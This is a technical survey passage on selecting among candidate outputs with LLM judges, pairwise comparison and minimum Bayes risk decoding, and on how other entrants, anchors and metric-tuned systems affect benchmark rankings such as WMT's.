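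1. Given a candidate's score, its expected quality is E[O | S] = r·S, because the slope between two standardised normal variables equals their correlation.
2. The program keeps the candidate with the highest score. The expected maximum of N independent standard normal draws is a known constant m_N, about 1.03 for N = 4.
3. The expected quality of the winner is therefore r·m_N. A perfect judge would get m_N, and a random choice would get 0.

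Choosing with the judge therefore gives a fraction r·m_N / m_N = r of the possible gain, regardless of the number of candidates. In the table, the quality of the candidates for each input has a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Candidates | Gain, perfect judge | Gain, r = 0.5 | Gain, r = 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 10.3 | 5.1 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 14.2 | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| 16 | 17.7 | 8.8 | 4.8 |
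| 100 | 25.1 | 12.5 | 6.8 |

Choosing from 4 candidates with the better judge improves quality more than choosing from 16 with the weaker one. If the candidates are nearly identical, the standard deviation of their quality is small, and even a perfect judge yields little improvement.

### A test on 5,000 prompts

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compares this formula with results on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Each prompt had four answers: two from Llama 3.3 70B with the same instructions, one from the same model with different instructions, and one from the larger Llama 405B. GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, without giving an explanation. Landesberg checked these scores against reference scores that came with the data, which are only a stand-in for true quality.

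The global correlation was 0.47 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.27. Because 81% of the variance in the reference scores was between prompts, the judge could do fairly well globally by recognising which prompts had good answers. Its picks recovered 21.0% of the possible gain, and it chose the best answer for 31.6% of the prompts, compared with about 25% for random choice.

The formula predicts 27%. Landesberg attributes the shortfall to ties, to quality that is not normally distributed, and to noise that varies with quality. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of comparisons between two answers to the same prompt were ties. On 99% of prompts, at least two answers shared the top score, and the program had to pick one of them at random. Suppose four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and all get the same score. A random pick then has an average quality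 of 0.74, compared with 0.90 for the best answer.

Tied scores were probably not the main problem, though. On 500 of the prompts, Landesberg averaged five scores per answer, which cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%. Accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so the judge still had trouble ranking the answers even when their scores differed.

A second test, with five judges on 500 prompts, fits the formula better.

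| Judge | Global correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

In every row, the share recovered is within six percentage points of the within-prompt correlation. Landesberg also recalibrated the judges' scores without changing their order. This raised the global correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged, as expected.

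The formula is only a rough guide on other data. On RewardBench 2, which has four answers per prompt, the within-prompt correlation was 0.63 and recovery was 86.7%. On HelpSteer2, which has two answers per prompt, the correlation was 0.62 but recovery was 49.5%. In a pilot with only 24 prompts, one model wrote all four answers, which is how developers usually rerank, and recovery was 2.2% despite a correlation of 0.29.

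The choice of test answers can also make a judge look much better than it is. Landesberg had a fifth, deliberately bad answer to each prompt. Including it raised the global correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at separating the four serious answers. A developer who plans to rerank similar candidates should therefore test the judge on similar candidates.

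### Replacing scores with comparisons

If the judge can detect differences between answers that its coarse scores don't show, asking it to compare the answers directly should help. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs of answers, again with GPT-5. The judge either scored the two answers separately or read them together and replied A, B or tie.

| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
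| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Right when not tied | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Share of the possible gain | 21.1% | 61.2% |

Most of the gain came from pairs that the separate scores had left tied. The reference scores favoured one answer in 3,662 of these pairs. Direct comparison picked a winner in 97.9% of those and was right 78.5% of the time. Yagubyan could not check whether the winners between nearly equal answers were better, but here they usually were. Accuracy was 66.3% when the reference scores were close and 94.1% when they were far apart.

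The 61.2% is flattering, because 500 of the pairs set a serious answer against a deliberately unhelpful one. Separate scoring had the same easy pairs, so the comparison between the two methods is still fair. It only covers a choice between two answers, however, and the results for four answers conflict:

- On 3,741 prompts, Landesberg ranked the four answers by the comparisons already available. This recovered 51.3%, against 20.7% for separate scores, but almost none of the prompts had all six comparisons.
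- In a stricter test, the judge compared all six pairs for every prompt, and separate scores did better. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 26.2% with separate scores and 12.3% with comparisons on 100 prompts. GPT-5 recovered 79.8% and 68.6% on 40 prompts. Comparing also used more than twice as many tokens.

The stricter test is better designed but has only 40 prompts. GPT-5's separate scores recovered 79.8% on those and 21.0% on the 5,000 prompts, so the 40 can't be typical. Comparison helped GPT-5 choose between two answers, but the gain can't be assumed to carry over to four without checking.

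### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Another way to choose needs no judge of quality at all. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding scores each candidate by its average similarity to the others and keeps the one with the highest average:

choice = argmaxₐ (1/(N − 1)) Σ_{b≠a} u(a, b)

Here u(a, b) is the similarity between candidates a and b, which MBR users call the utility function.

Minimum Bayes risk decoding takes its name from decision theory, where risk means expected loss. Suppose the probability P(y | s) that a translation system gives to a translation y of the source s is the probability that y is the right one. If y is right, choosing a has utility u(a, y). The best choice maximises the expected utility, Σ_y P(y | s)·u(a, y), which is the same as minimising the expected loss. A program can't list every possible translation, so it samples some from the system. Probable translations, and small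 variations on them, turn up often in the sample, so the average of u(a, y) over the sample approximates the sum.

Shankar Kumar and William Byrne brought minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding to machine translation in 2004, after researchers had used it in speech recognition. The similarity measures of that period mostly counted shared words. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues used trained translation metrics instead in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2022). These metrics normally compare a translation with a reference, and MBR decoding uses each of the other candidates in turn as the reference.

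The permit sentence shows how the choice depends on u. Let u be the word-overlap F1, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both translations. A has 11 words, B has 9 and C has 10. A and C share 9 words, and B shares 7 with each of them.

| | With A | With B | With C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ("is valid for 90 days") | | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| B (wrong price) | 0.70 | | 0.74 | 0.72 |
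| C ("is worth 90 days") | 0.86 | 0.74 | | 0.80 |

The rule picks C, which a human rater scored 65, over A, which scored 95. C wins because it is one word shorter than A and so loses less when the program compares it with B.

### When consensus picks the wrong candidate

The similarity measure is partly at fault. Word overlap ignores the fact that "is valid for" and "lasts" mean the same thing, and it counts a wrong price as one word among many. Suppose u were instead the share of two facts, the price and the meaning of "vale", on which two translations agree. A and B agree about "vale", A and C agree about the price, and B and C agree about neither. The average is then 0.5 for A and 0.25 for each of the others, so A wins even though no other candidate has both facts right.

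Even this better measure fails if several systems make the same mistake. Suppose two more systems also write "is worth 90 days" with the right price. C now agrees completely with two candidates and averages 0.625, while A stays at 0.5. The program cannot detect that the majority is wrong because it never checks the translation against the source. Shared mistakes are more likely when the candidates are repeated samples from one system, as with GPT-4.1's repeated wrong answers in Ding's study.

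Very small pools don't work either. With two candidates and a symmetric measure, both get the same average, so the rule gives no way to pick between them. With three, a single odd word can determine which one is picked, as it did for C.

A developer who can check several candidates doesn't have to rely on the consensus. *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025) starts from 100 program fixes per problem, ten from each of ten models, and selects ten, since developers are unlikely to review more. One of its strategies picks fixes that differ from one another, so that the shortlist isn't filled with variations of one popular but wrong fix.

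### PEAR as the utility function

The *PEAR* metric can also replace u(a, b). It reads the source and predicts how much better a is than b, so a candidate's average becomes its expected margin over the other candidates, whether or not it resembles them. The permit sentence's candidates have MQM scores of 0, −5 and −1. If PEAR predicted the differences perfectly, the average margins would be 3 for A, −4.5 for B and 1.5 for C, and A would win even if the pool contained more copies of C.

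The developers tested this on the English side of the WMT 2024 data. A translation system produced 100 German and 100 Japanese candidates for each segment. The developers then chose from each set with PEAR, COMET-22 or BLEURT-20. The last two are trained metrics of similar size that compare a translation with a reference. Three other metrics scored the chosen translations. For MetricX, a score closer to zero is better.

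| Utility function | XCOMET, German | COMETKiwi, German | MetricX, German | XCOMET, Japanese | COMETKiwi, Japanese | MetricX, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEAR, every ordered pair | 0.855 | 0.731 | −5.2 | 0.810 | 0.685 | −6.4 |
| PEAR, each pair once | 0.854 | 0.731 | −5.4 | 0.809 | 0.685 | −6.7 |
| COMET-22 | 0.844 | 0.730 | −6.6 | 0.798 | 0.684 | −7.8 |
| BLEURT-20 | 0.842 | 0.728 | −6.3 | 0.796 | 0.683 | −6.9 |

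PEAR's choices scored best on all six checks, but their COMETKiwi scores beat those of COMET-22's choices by only 0.001. Scoring each pair once and flipping the sign for the other order cuts the comparisons for one segment from 9,900 to 4,950. This made the results up to 0.3 points worse on MetricX and barely changed them on the other two metrics.

Only automatic metrics, not human raters, scored the chosen translations. These metrics may favor the same translations as PEAR because they were also trained on human scores from WMT. If a translation is chosen because one metric overrates it, similar metrics will tend to overrate it too. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) addresses this problem.

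The experiment also leaves out the most obvious alternative, the matched metric that scores one translation at a time. That metric agreed with human raters almost as often as PEAR did, so it might have chosen translations almost as well with 100 runs per segment instead of 4,950.

### Selecting solutions to mathematics problems

Mathematics is a good place to test selection because a program can check the final answer. The usual baseline is majority voting, which keeps the most common final answer. This is MBR decoding with a utility of 1 when two solutions reach the same answer and 0 when they don't.

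In *GenSelect*, Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) had a language model read up to 16 solutions in one prompt, reason about them at length and return the number of the best one. When there are more solutions, the model judges them in groups and then compares the winners in another round. The researchers tested this on 256 problems from two American competitions, AIME and HMMT. The open-weight model QwQ-32B wrote 64 solutions to each problem and also judged them, except where the table names another judge. The last column shows Landesberg's measure, calculated from the paper's figures. It is the share of the distance between an average solution and a perfect choice that the judge covers.

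| Selection method | Accuracy | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| An average solution | 60.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, a reward model that scores each solution alone | 66.8% | 27% |
| Majority vote | 68.4% | 33% |
| QwQ's yes-or-no verdicts on each solution alone | 69.1% | 36% |
| GenSelect, one run | 72.1% | 48% |
| GenSelect, majority of eight runs | 73.4% | 53% |
| At least one correct solution among the 64 | 85.2% | 100% |

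With the same model as judge, comparison beat separate verdicts by 3 percentage points, or about eight problems. Some of that gain may come from favoring the most common answer. The GenSelect prompt instructs the model to start by grouping the solutions by final answer, so it can see which answer is most common, unlike a model that judges one solution at a time. The test would separate the effect of comparison from that of consensus if the separate verdicts also came with the vote counts.

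Accuracy for a single run stayed between 72.1% and 72.6% whether the model compared 2, 4, 8 or 16 solutions at once. Larger groups take much less compute, because choosing among 64 solutions takes 63 comparisons in pairs but only five in groups of 16. An earlier version of the method in *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025) had no knockout rounds and became unstable above 32 solutions, when they no longer all fitted in one prompt.

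Judging also uses computing time that could go to generating more solutions. Toshniwal and colleagues compared majority voting over 2N solutions with generating N solutions and running GenSelect N times. With N = 16, GenSelect scored higher than voting, with 71.9% against 68.0% for QwQ and 87.1% against 84.4% for the stronger DeepSeek-R1. With N = 4, voting was slightly better for DeepSeek-R1 (82.8% against 82.4%).

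Majority voting fails when wrong answers are common. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues, 2026), a model with 1.7 billion parameters wrote eight solutions to each problem from the 2025 HMMT. The average solution and the majority vote were each right 25.0% of the time, although at least one of the eight solutions was right on 53.3% of the problems. After reinforcement learning that rewarded it for picking correct solutions, the same model chose correctly on 36.3%. On the 2024 AIME, where voting worked well, the trained model did only slightly better than the vote (65.0% against 63.3%). The study shows that a model can learn to select solutions, but it doesn't show that comparing them works better than scoring each one separately, because it didn't include a judge that does the latter.

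Niu and colleagues used their Ranking Reward Model, which ranks four answers at a time, to choose among mathematics solutions. It matched or beat a reward model that scores each answer alone, and the gap widened as the number of solutions grew. As in their training experiments, the two models had learned from different data.

### Choosing among proofs

Comparison loses its advantage on proofs, which are harder to judge than final answers. Dekoninck and colleagues had found that pairwise tournaments chose better proofs than separate grading, but Ma and colleagues had found the reverse. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, repeated the experiment on both teams' data with two large open-weight models. One method compared every pair of proofs and kept the proof with the most wins. The other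 averaged 32 separate judgements of each proof.

Neither comparing proofs in pairs nor judging them separately was consistently more accurate. The result depended on the model and the dataset, and one dataset has only 29 problems, so a single problem moves accuracy by 3.4 points. The results still slightly favor comparison because it used fewer model calls. For 16 proofs, comparing every pair takes 120 calls, while judging them separately takes 512.

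Both methods need too many model calls when there are hundreds of proofs, so Mahdavi and colleagues combined them. A knockout tournament reduces the pool to a shortlist, and the model then judges each shortlisted proof many times. Reducing 256 proofs to 16 takes about 240 comparisons, and judging each of those 16 proofs 32 times adds 512 calls, whereas judging all 256 proofs 32 times would take 8,192. On problems with a checkable answer, the combination did at least as well as either method alone. On one difficult problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, it selected a correct proof in half of the attempts, while the simpler baseline never did.

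A large pool also gives a judge more chances to accept a wrong answer. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 grade 48 proofs of two very hard problems, and it accepted seven that contained critical errors. Taking the majority of five verdicts did not help, and neither did putting a correct solution in the prompt. If correct proofs are rare, the selected proof may be the most convincing wrong one.

### Choosing among programs and commands

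Choosing among programs has the same problem with ties that Landesberg found. In *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), judges that scored each program separately from 1 to 5 often couldn't distinguish similar candidates. Removing the comments from the code also lowered their accuracy. Comments don't affect what a program does, so the judges must have relied partly on the programmer's explanation, which can be wrong.

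A program has the advantage that a judge can run it. *ExPairT-LLM* (2025) uses this to turn a vague question about which program is better into a precise one:

1. It runs all the candidate programs on some inputs and groups the programs that give the same outputs.
2. For each pair of groups, it shows a language model the input and the two outputs and asks which output fits the task. The group with the most wins goes through.
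3. It asks the model for an input on which two programs in the winning group would behave differently, and runs both programs to check.
4. If they do differ, it repeats the process with the new input.

In the paper's example, four programs form three groups on the input "Banana". The two programs in the winning group look equivalent until the model suggests the input "Apple", which separates them. Here comparison helps the judge read the candidates, and the differences between them also determine what to test next.

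Other researchers compare candidates on one aspect at a time. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) runs a knockout tournament among eight solutions and decides each match by a vote among several comparisons, each on a different aspect, so one mistaken comparison need not eliminate the best solution. Developers can also add their own aspect and give it extra weight. In the paper's tests, this steered the choice towards shorter mathematics solutions or more aggressive chess moves.

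*Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) applies selection to agents that work by typing commands into a computer. A bad command can damage the files the agent is working on, so the model proposes eight commands at each step and chooses one before anything runs. The table shows how often a 9-billion-parameter model completed its tasks when it also acted as the judge, and how much text it wrote in that role.

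| How the model chose | Tasks completed | Judge's output per run |
|---|---|---|
| No choice, one command proposed | 50.0% | |
| All eight commands in one prompt | 51.0% | 600 tokens |
| Each command scored alone | slightly above 51.0% | 7,000 tokens |
| All 28 pairs | 54.8% | 125,700 tokens |

Comparing in pairs was clearly the best method, but it required by far the most computation. GenSelect's larger groups had not reduced accuracy, whereas here showing the judge all eight commands in one prompt was hardly better than not choosing. Kang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge struggles with a long list, which fits the difference in size between the 9-billion-parameter model and QwQ-32B. Using a better judge helped more than changing the method. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol chose from all eight commands in one prompt, the same small model completed 68.0% of its tasks.

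The experiment also tested whether the judge needs to write out its reasoning, which might have explained why only some of the prompted judges gained from comparison. With the 9-billion-parameter model, replying with only A or B worked better than reasoning first and cut the estimated token cost by 20.9%. With the 4- and 27-billion-parameter versions, replying with only the letter was cheaper but led to fewer completed tasks.

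## Ranking systems when scores depend on the other entrants

A benchmark combines judgements over many inputs to rank whole systems, so pool dependence can affect rankings as well as the choice of the best candidate for a single input. A system's position can change when others join or leave, even if its own outputs stay the same. Some changes are harmless, such as when a strong newcomer moves every system below it down a place. It is a problem if adding the newcomer reverses the order of two existing systems.

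### How a weak entrant can reverse a ranking

In a hypothetical benchmark, systems P and Q each answer five inputs, and a weaker system, W, joins later. The judge scores each output on its own from 0 to 100, and rank 1 is best.

| Input | P | Q | W | Ranks of P, Q | Ranks of P, Q, W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 75 | 50 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 90 | 80 | 45 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | 95 | 70 | 55 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
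| 4 | 60 | 80 | 70 | 2, 1 | 3, 1, 2 |
| 5 | 65 | 80 | 70 | 2, 1 | 3, 1, 2 |
| **Average** | 81 | 77 | 58 | 1.4, 1.6 | 1.8, 1.6, 2.6 |

P has a better average rank than Q when only the two compete, but Q overtakes P when W joins. W is by far the worst of the three and never beats Q, but it beats P on the two inputs where P does badly, so P drops an extra place on each. The average scores of 81 and 77 don't change, because the judge scored every output alone.

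### The same effect in WMT's rankings

Scoring outputs separately did not fully remove the influence of other systems on WMT's official rankings. The rankings used standardised scores, which subtract a rater's mean score from each raw score and divide by that rater's standard deviation. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, shows how a translation's standardised score therefore depends on the other translations the rater scored. A translation with a raw score of 50 gets a standardised score of 0 if the rater's other three scores are 25, 50 and 75, 0.39 if they are 0, 25 and 75, and −0.39 if they are 25, 75 and 100.

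This does little harm if every rater sees all the systems about equally often. Raters who scored sentences out of context generally saw them that way, because nearly every task of 100 translations included every system. In 2019 WMT began showing some raters whole documents, which left too little room in a task for every system. In that year's English–Lithuanian evaluation, one system appeared in 40 tasks and another in 38, but only 17 tasks included both.

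Knowles deleted one system's scores, recalculated the rankings and counted how often the order of the remaining systems changed.

| System removed | Rankings changed, sentences out of context | Rankings changed, whole documents |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest-ranked | 4 of 21 | 18 of 25 |
| The highest-ranked | 0 of 21 | 17 of 25 |

Many of these changes were swaps between systems of nearly equal quality, but some were larger. For English–German in 2020, Knowles lowered only the scores of the human translations in the competition. Dividing them by 1.5 put the AFRL system significantly ahead of PROMT_NMT, and dividing them by 2 put PROMT_NMT significantly ahead of AFRL. Knowles chose this case because the effect was dramatic, and it was unusual in having several human translations.

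### What a benchmark needs

If scores depend on context, a benchmark has to give every system the same contexts, or at least draw them in the same way for the same inputs. Knowles suggests scoring all systems on the same documents as a simple first step. To compare results from one year to the next, the organisers also need to keep part of the context unchanged. They have to publish the pool from which the contexts are drawn, since the scores are hard to interpret without it.

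WMT's automatic ranking for 2025, AutoRank, shows why. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, calculate it in three steps:

1. For each metric, they subtract the median of the entrants' scores and divide by the distance between the top score and the 25th percentile.
2. They average the results over the metrics.
3. They stretch the averages so that the best system gets 1 and the worst gets N, the number of systems.

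AutoRank for English–Bhojpuri used only one metric, chrF++, which makes the effect of the other entrants easy to calculate. The best of the 35 systems scored 40.6 and the worst 2.3. IRB-MT scored 28.9, so its AutoRank was 1 + 34 × (40.6 − 28.9)/(40.6 − 2.3) = 11.4. Without the worst system, the lowest score would be 9.7, and IRB-MT would get 1 + 33 × (40.6 − 28.9)/(40.6 − 9.7) = 13.5 for the same translations.

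A change like this can reorder the remaining systems only when there are several metrics, because the divisor in step 1 depends on the entrants and determines each metric's weight. The organisers released all the translations and automatic scores, so anyone can recalculate the ranking for a different pool.

Benchmarks have four main ways to limit pool dependence. The table gives the number of times the judge has to run for each input.

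| Method | Runs for 20 systems | Runs to add one more | What two years must share, besides the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random contexts, one per output | 20 | 1 | The pool that supplies the contexts |
| Every pair | 190 | 20 | Some of the systems |
| One fixed anchor | 20 | 1 | The anchor |
| Outputs that humans have already scored | 20 | 1 | The scored outputs |

### Random contexts

The simplest method is to score each output beside others chosen at random and report the plain average, as Zouhar and colleagues do with human raters. The average is easy to interpret because it stays on the raters' scale, and the half-point effect of a stronger neighbour is small enough to mostly average out.

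Chance still decides which neighbours a system gets, so the method needs many inputs. WMT also sampled its documents at random, but with only a few per task, raters still got uneven mixtures of systems. An automatic judge can repeat the scoring with new contexts, but five rounds take five times as many runs. Using each of the 19 other systems once as context for every output would remove this element of chance, but it would take 380 runs per input. The average would still depend on which 20 systems had entered.

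### Every pair and a Bradley–Terry model

Another method is to compare every pair of systems on every input and fit a Bradley–Terry model, the same model that ReMedy uses for pairs of translations. It gives each system i a strength sᵢ, such that

P(i beats j) = e^sᵢ / (e^sᵢ + e^sⱼ)

The fitting program looks for the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most probable. In the invented benchmark, P beat Q on three inputs and W on three. Q beat P on two and W on all five, and W beat P on two. The best-fitting strengths are 1.24 for P, 1.55 for Q and 0 for W. The model's probability that P beats Q is therefore

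e^1.24 / (e^1.24 + e^1.55) = 3.46 / (3.46 + 4.71) = 0.42

although P won three of their five meetings. Bradley–Terry puts Q first, just as average rank did. In fact, when every pair of systems meets equally often, the strengths always follow the total number of wins. So the model doesn't remove pool dependence. It does correct for an uneven schedule, in which one system has met mostly weak opponents and another mostly strong ones. The share of comparisons won, WMT's old official score, had no such correction.

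A fitted strength also doesn't measure absolute quality, because the model, like ReMedy's training loss, depends only on the gaps. A gap of 1.55 could separate an excellent system from a good one or a bad system from a useless one. Strengths from two different years are comparable only if some systems took part in both.

The other drawback is the number of judgements required. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) compared all pairs of 22 language models on 750 prompts, which took 173,250 judgements from each judge.

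Choosing prompts more carefully can reduce the number of judgements needed. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) estimates how likely one model is to win on each prompt and uses the estimates to decide which prompts to sample. Estimates from a language model that read only the prompts were significantly better than estimates based on how much the wording of the two answers differed.

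### One fixed anchor

Comparing every system with one fixed anchor takes 20 judgements per input for 20 systems, instead of the 190 needed to compare every pair. If the judge's graded differences were perfectly consistent, the choice of anchor would not matter. PEAR's are only roughly consistent, so its developers used the WMT 2024 data to test how much the choice matters.

*PEAR* first used the human reference as the anchor. The smaller PEAR metric then had an average agreement of 70.3 with human raters, versus 70.1 when it compared the systems directly. The paper next used the output of six machine translation systems as anchors, one at a time, and removed the anchor system from the benchmark each time. One of the six, MSLC, was far worse than the rest, with an English–German MQM score of −13.46, while Llama3-70B scored −3.62. *PEAR* reports that the metric's rank among all the metrics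 stayed stable with every anchor and was largely unchanged even with MSLC.

So PEAR doesn't need a human reference, or even a good translation, as its anchor. But rank is a coarse measure, and PEAR's agreement with raters could fall without changing its rank. The developers reported ranks because each anchor removes a different system from the benchmark, so the agreement figures can't be compared across anchors.

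The test also covered anchors that were poor in general, not anchors biased towards one entrant. If an anchor comes from the same model family as an entrant and makes the same mistakes, a judge might see little difference between the two and mark down a correct translation for departing from the anchor. An evaluator could test this by choosing an anchor from one entrant's family and checking whether that entrant rises or falls relative to its place in the human ranking.

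The anchor matters more for language-model judges that give a verdict instead of a score. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used each of their 22 models in turn as the anchor and compared each resulting ranking with the one from comparing all pairs. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, with a Kendall's tau of 0.957. The worst was o3, the strongest model in the set, at 0.818, and the weak Llama 4 Maverick did little better at 0.827. Across five judges, changing the anchor moved agreement with a human ranking by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge, while changing the judge moved it by 0.18 when every pair was compared.

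A very strong anchor wastes most of the comparisons. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and a prompt that every model loses does little to rank them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore measure how often two models get different verdicts against the same anchor. Verdicts differed on 45% of prompts with o3 as the anchor and on 61% with o3 Mini, the best anchor by this measure. To detect that one model wins 55% of the prompts on which the verdicts differ, a benchmark needs 617 such prompts. It would therefore need 1,372 prompts in total with o3 as the anchor and 1,012 with o3 Mini, both more than the 750 available.

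The invented benchmark suggests why PEAR coped with a weak anchor. If W is the anchor and only wins count, P wins three of five and Q wins all five, so Q comes first. If the size of each difference counts, P beats W by 23 points on average and Q by 19, so P comes first, as it does on average scores. PEAR predicts the size of the difference, which can separate two systems even when both always beat the anchor. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that using the margin of each win cut the number of prompts needed from 1,143 to 930 at an average anchor's rate. However, the two studies measured different things, so this may not be the whole explanation.

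Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend a mid-ranked anchor and found that ten prompts were enough to identify the worst anchors. When there are only three systems, they advise comparing all pairs, because that takes no more judgements than comparing each system with an outside anchor. As the entrants improve, however, a mid-ranked anchor stops being mid-ranked, and replacing it breaks the link with earlier results. Organisers could use the old and new anchors together for one year to connect the two scales.

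### Outputs that humans have already scored

A benchmark may already have human scores for older systems' outputs on the same inputs. The judge can use those outputs and scores as context when it scores a new system, as one version of COMET-poly does. Every new system then gets the same context, regardless of which other systems enter that year.

In *From Jack of All Trades to Master of One*, Finkelstein, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to a prompted language model, using past ratings from a fixed test set as examples. On detailed translation evaluation, their judge outperformed XCOMET, a trained metric that marks errors, by 54% on the WMT 2023 test set and 119% on the 2024 one. XCOMET is a different kind of judge, so some of the gain may come from the language model itself.

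Reusing scores saves money only if the test set stays the same, and human raters must first score a range of systems. A fixed test set also becomes less useful over time, because developers may train on it and new systems may make kinds of errors that none of the old outputs contain. If the older systems were much weaker, the examples will be of little help in telling the best systems apart. The old human scores may also depend on which outputs the raters saw at the time.

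### When a metric has already selected the outputs

None of these methods helps if the entrants have used the judge, or something like it, for reranking or as a training reward. Kocmi and colleagues warned that their automatic ranking might favour systems that use quality estimation reranking or minimum Bayes risk decoding.

The reranking formula from the previous section can estimate the size of this bias. Suppose a system uses a metric to choose among 100 candidates whose quality has a standard deviation of 10 points. The metric's scores have the same spread and a within-input correlation of 0.5 with quality. The chosen candidate is then 12.5 points better than an average one, but its score is 25.1 points higher, because choosing by the metric favors candidates that the metric overrates. If the same metric ranks the systems, the reranked system's improvement appears twice as large as it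 is. A different metric would exaggerate the improvement less, depending on how much its errors differ from the first metric's.

AutoRank combined several kinds of metric for this reason, but its designers acknowledge that some teams had used even GEMBA, its language-model judge, as a reward. The metrics also disagreed sharply about some systems. For English–Czech, XCOMET ranked a system called Laniqo second of 42, while GEMBA with GPT-4.1 ranked it 30th. Tuning or reranking with a trained metric could produce such a gap, but the cause can't be determined from the scores.

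The automatic ranking also decided which systems human raters would see. For each language pair, the organisers took the eight best systems that met their limits on size and openness, then added the best of the rest until they had about 18. AutoRank was the final result for the others. Human raters can correct the score of an overrated system, but not that of an underrated one eliminated before they saw it. This selection also let through systems that wrote in the wrong language, dialect or script.

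When Lavie and colleagues removed the systems that teams had probably tuned on metrics, Polycand-2 agreed better with human raters, but not every other kind of judge did. The table shows soft pairwise accuracy for whole systems.

| Judge | What it reads | All systems | Without likely metric-tuned systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | The source, the translation and a reference | 0.709 | 0.770 |
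| Polycand-2 | The source, the translation and two others | 0.626 | 0.687 |
| Sentinel-cand | The translation only | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| YiSi-1 | The translation and a reference | 0.791 | 0.789 |
| GPT-4.1 | The source and the translation | 0.849 | 0.840 |

Polycand-2 and COMET-22 improved by the same amount, so giving a metric other translations as input doesn't seem to have made the bias worse either. The remaining systems were probably not just easier to rank, because YiSi-1 and GPT-4.1 did slightly worse on them. Sentinel-cand, which cannot check a translation against its source, had the largest gain in the table. This suggests that tuned systems had learned to produce text that trained metrics score highly whatever the source. Some of the change may still come from having fewer systems to rank, since a few language-model judges, such as Command R7B (from 0.568 to 0.478), got clearly worse.

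The choice of entrants therefore also affects which judge looks best. YiSi-1 led COMET-22 by 0.082 with all the systems included, but by only 0.019 without the tuned ones. A single system can change a correlation even more. For English–Russian in 2019, Mathur and colleagues found that YiSi-2 had a correlation of −0.77 with human scores because it gave one very bad system a high score. Without that system, the correlation was 0.13.

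Lavie and colleagues caution developers against using a metric to compare versions of a system if that metric was used in the system's training. The same caution makes sense for anchors and context candidates. If several of them come from systems tuned on one metric, they may share faults that the metric fails to detect, and a judge that compares them could mistake those faults for correct translations.
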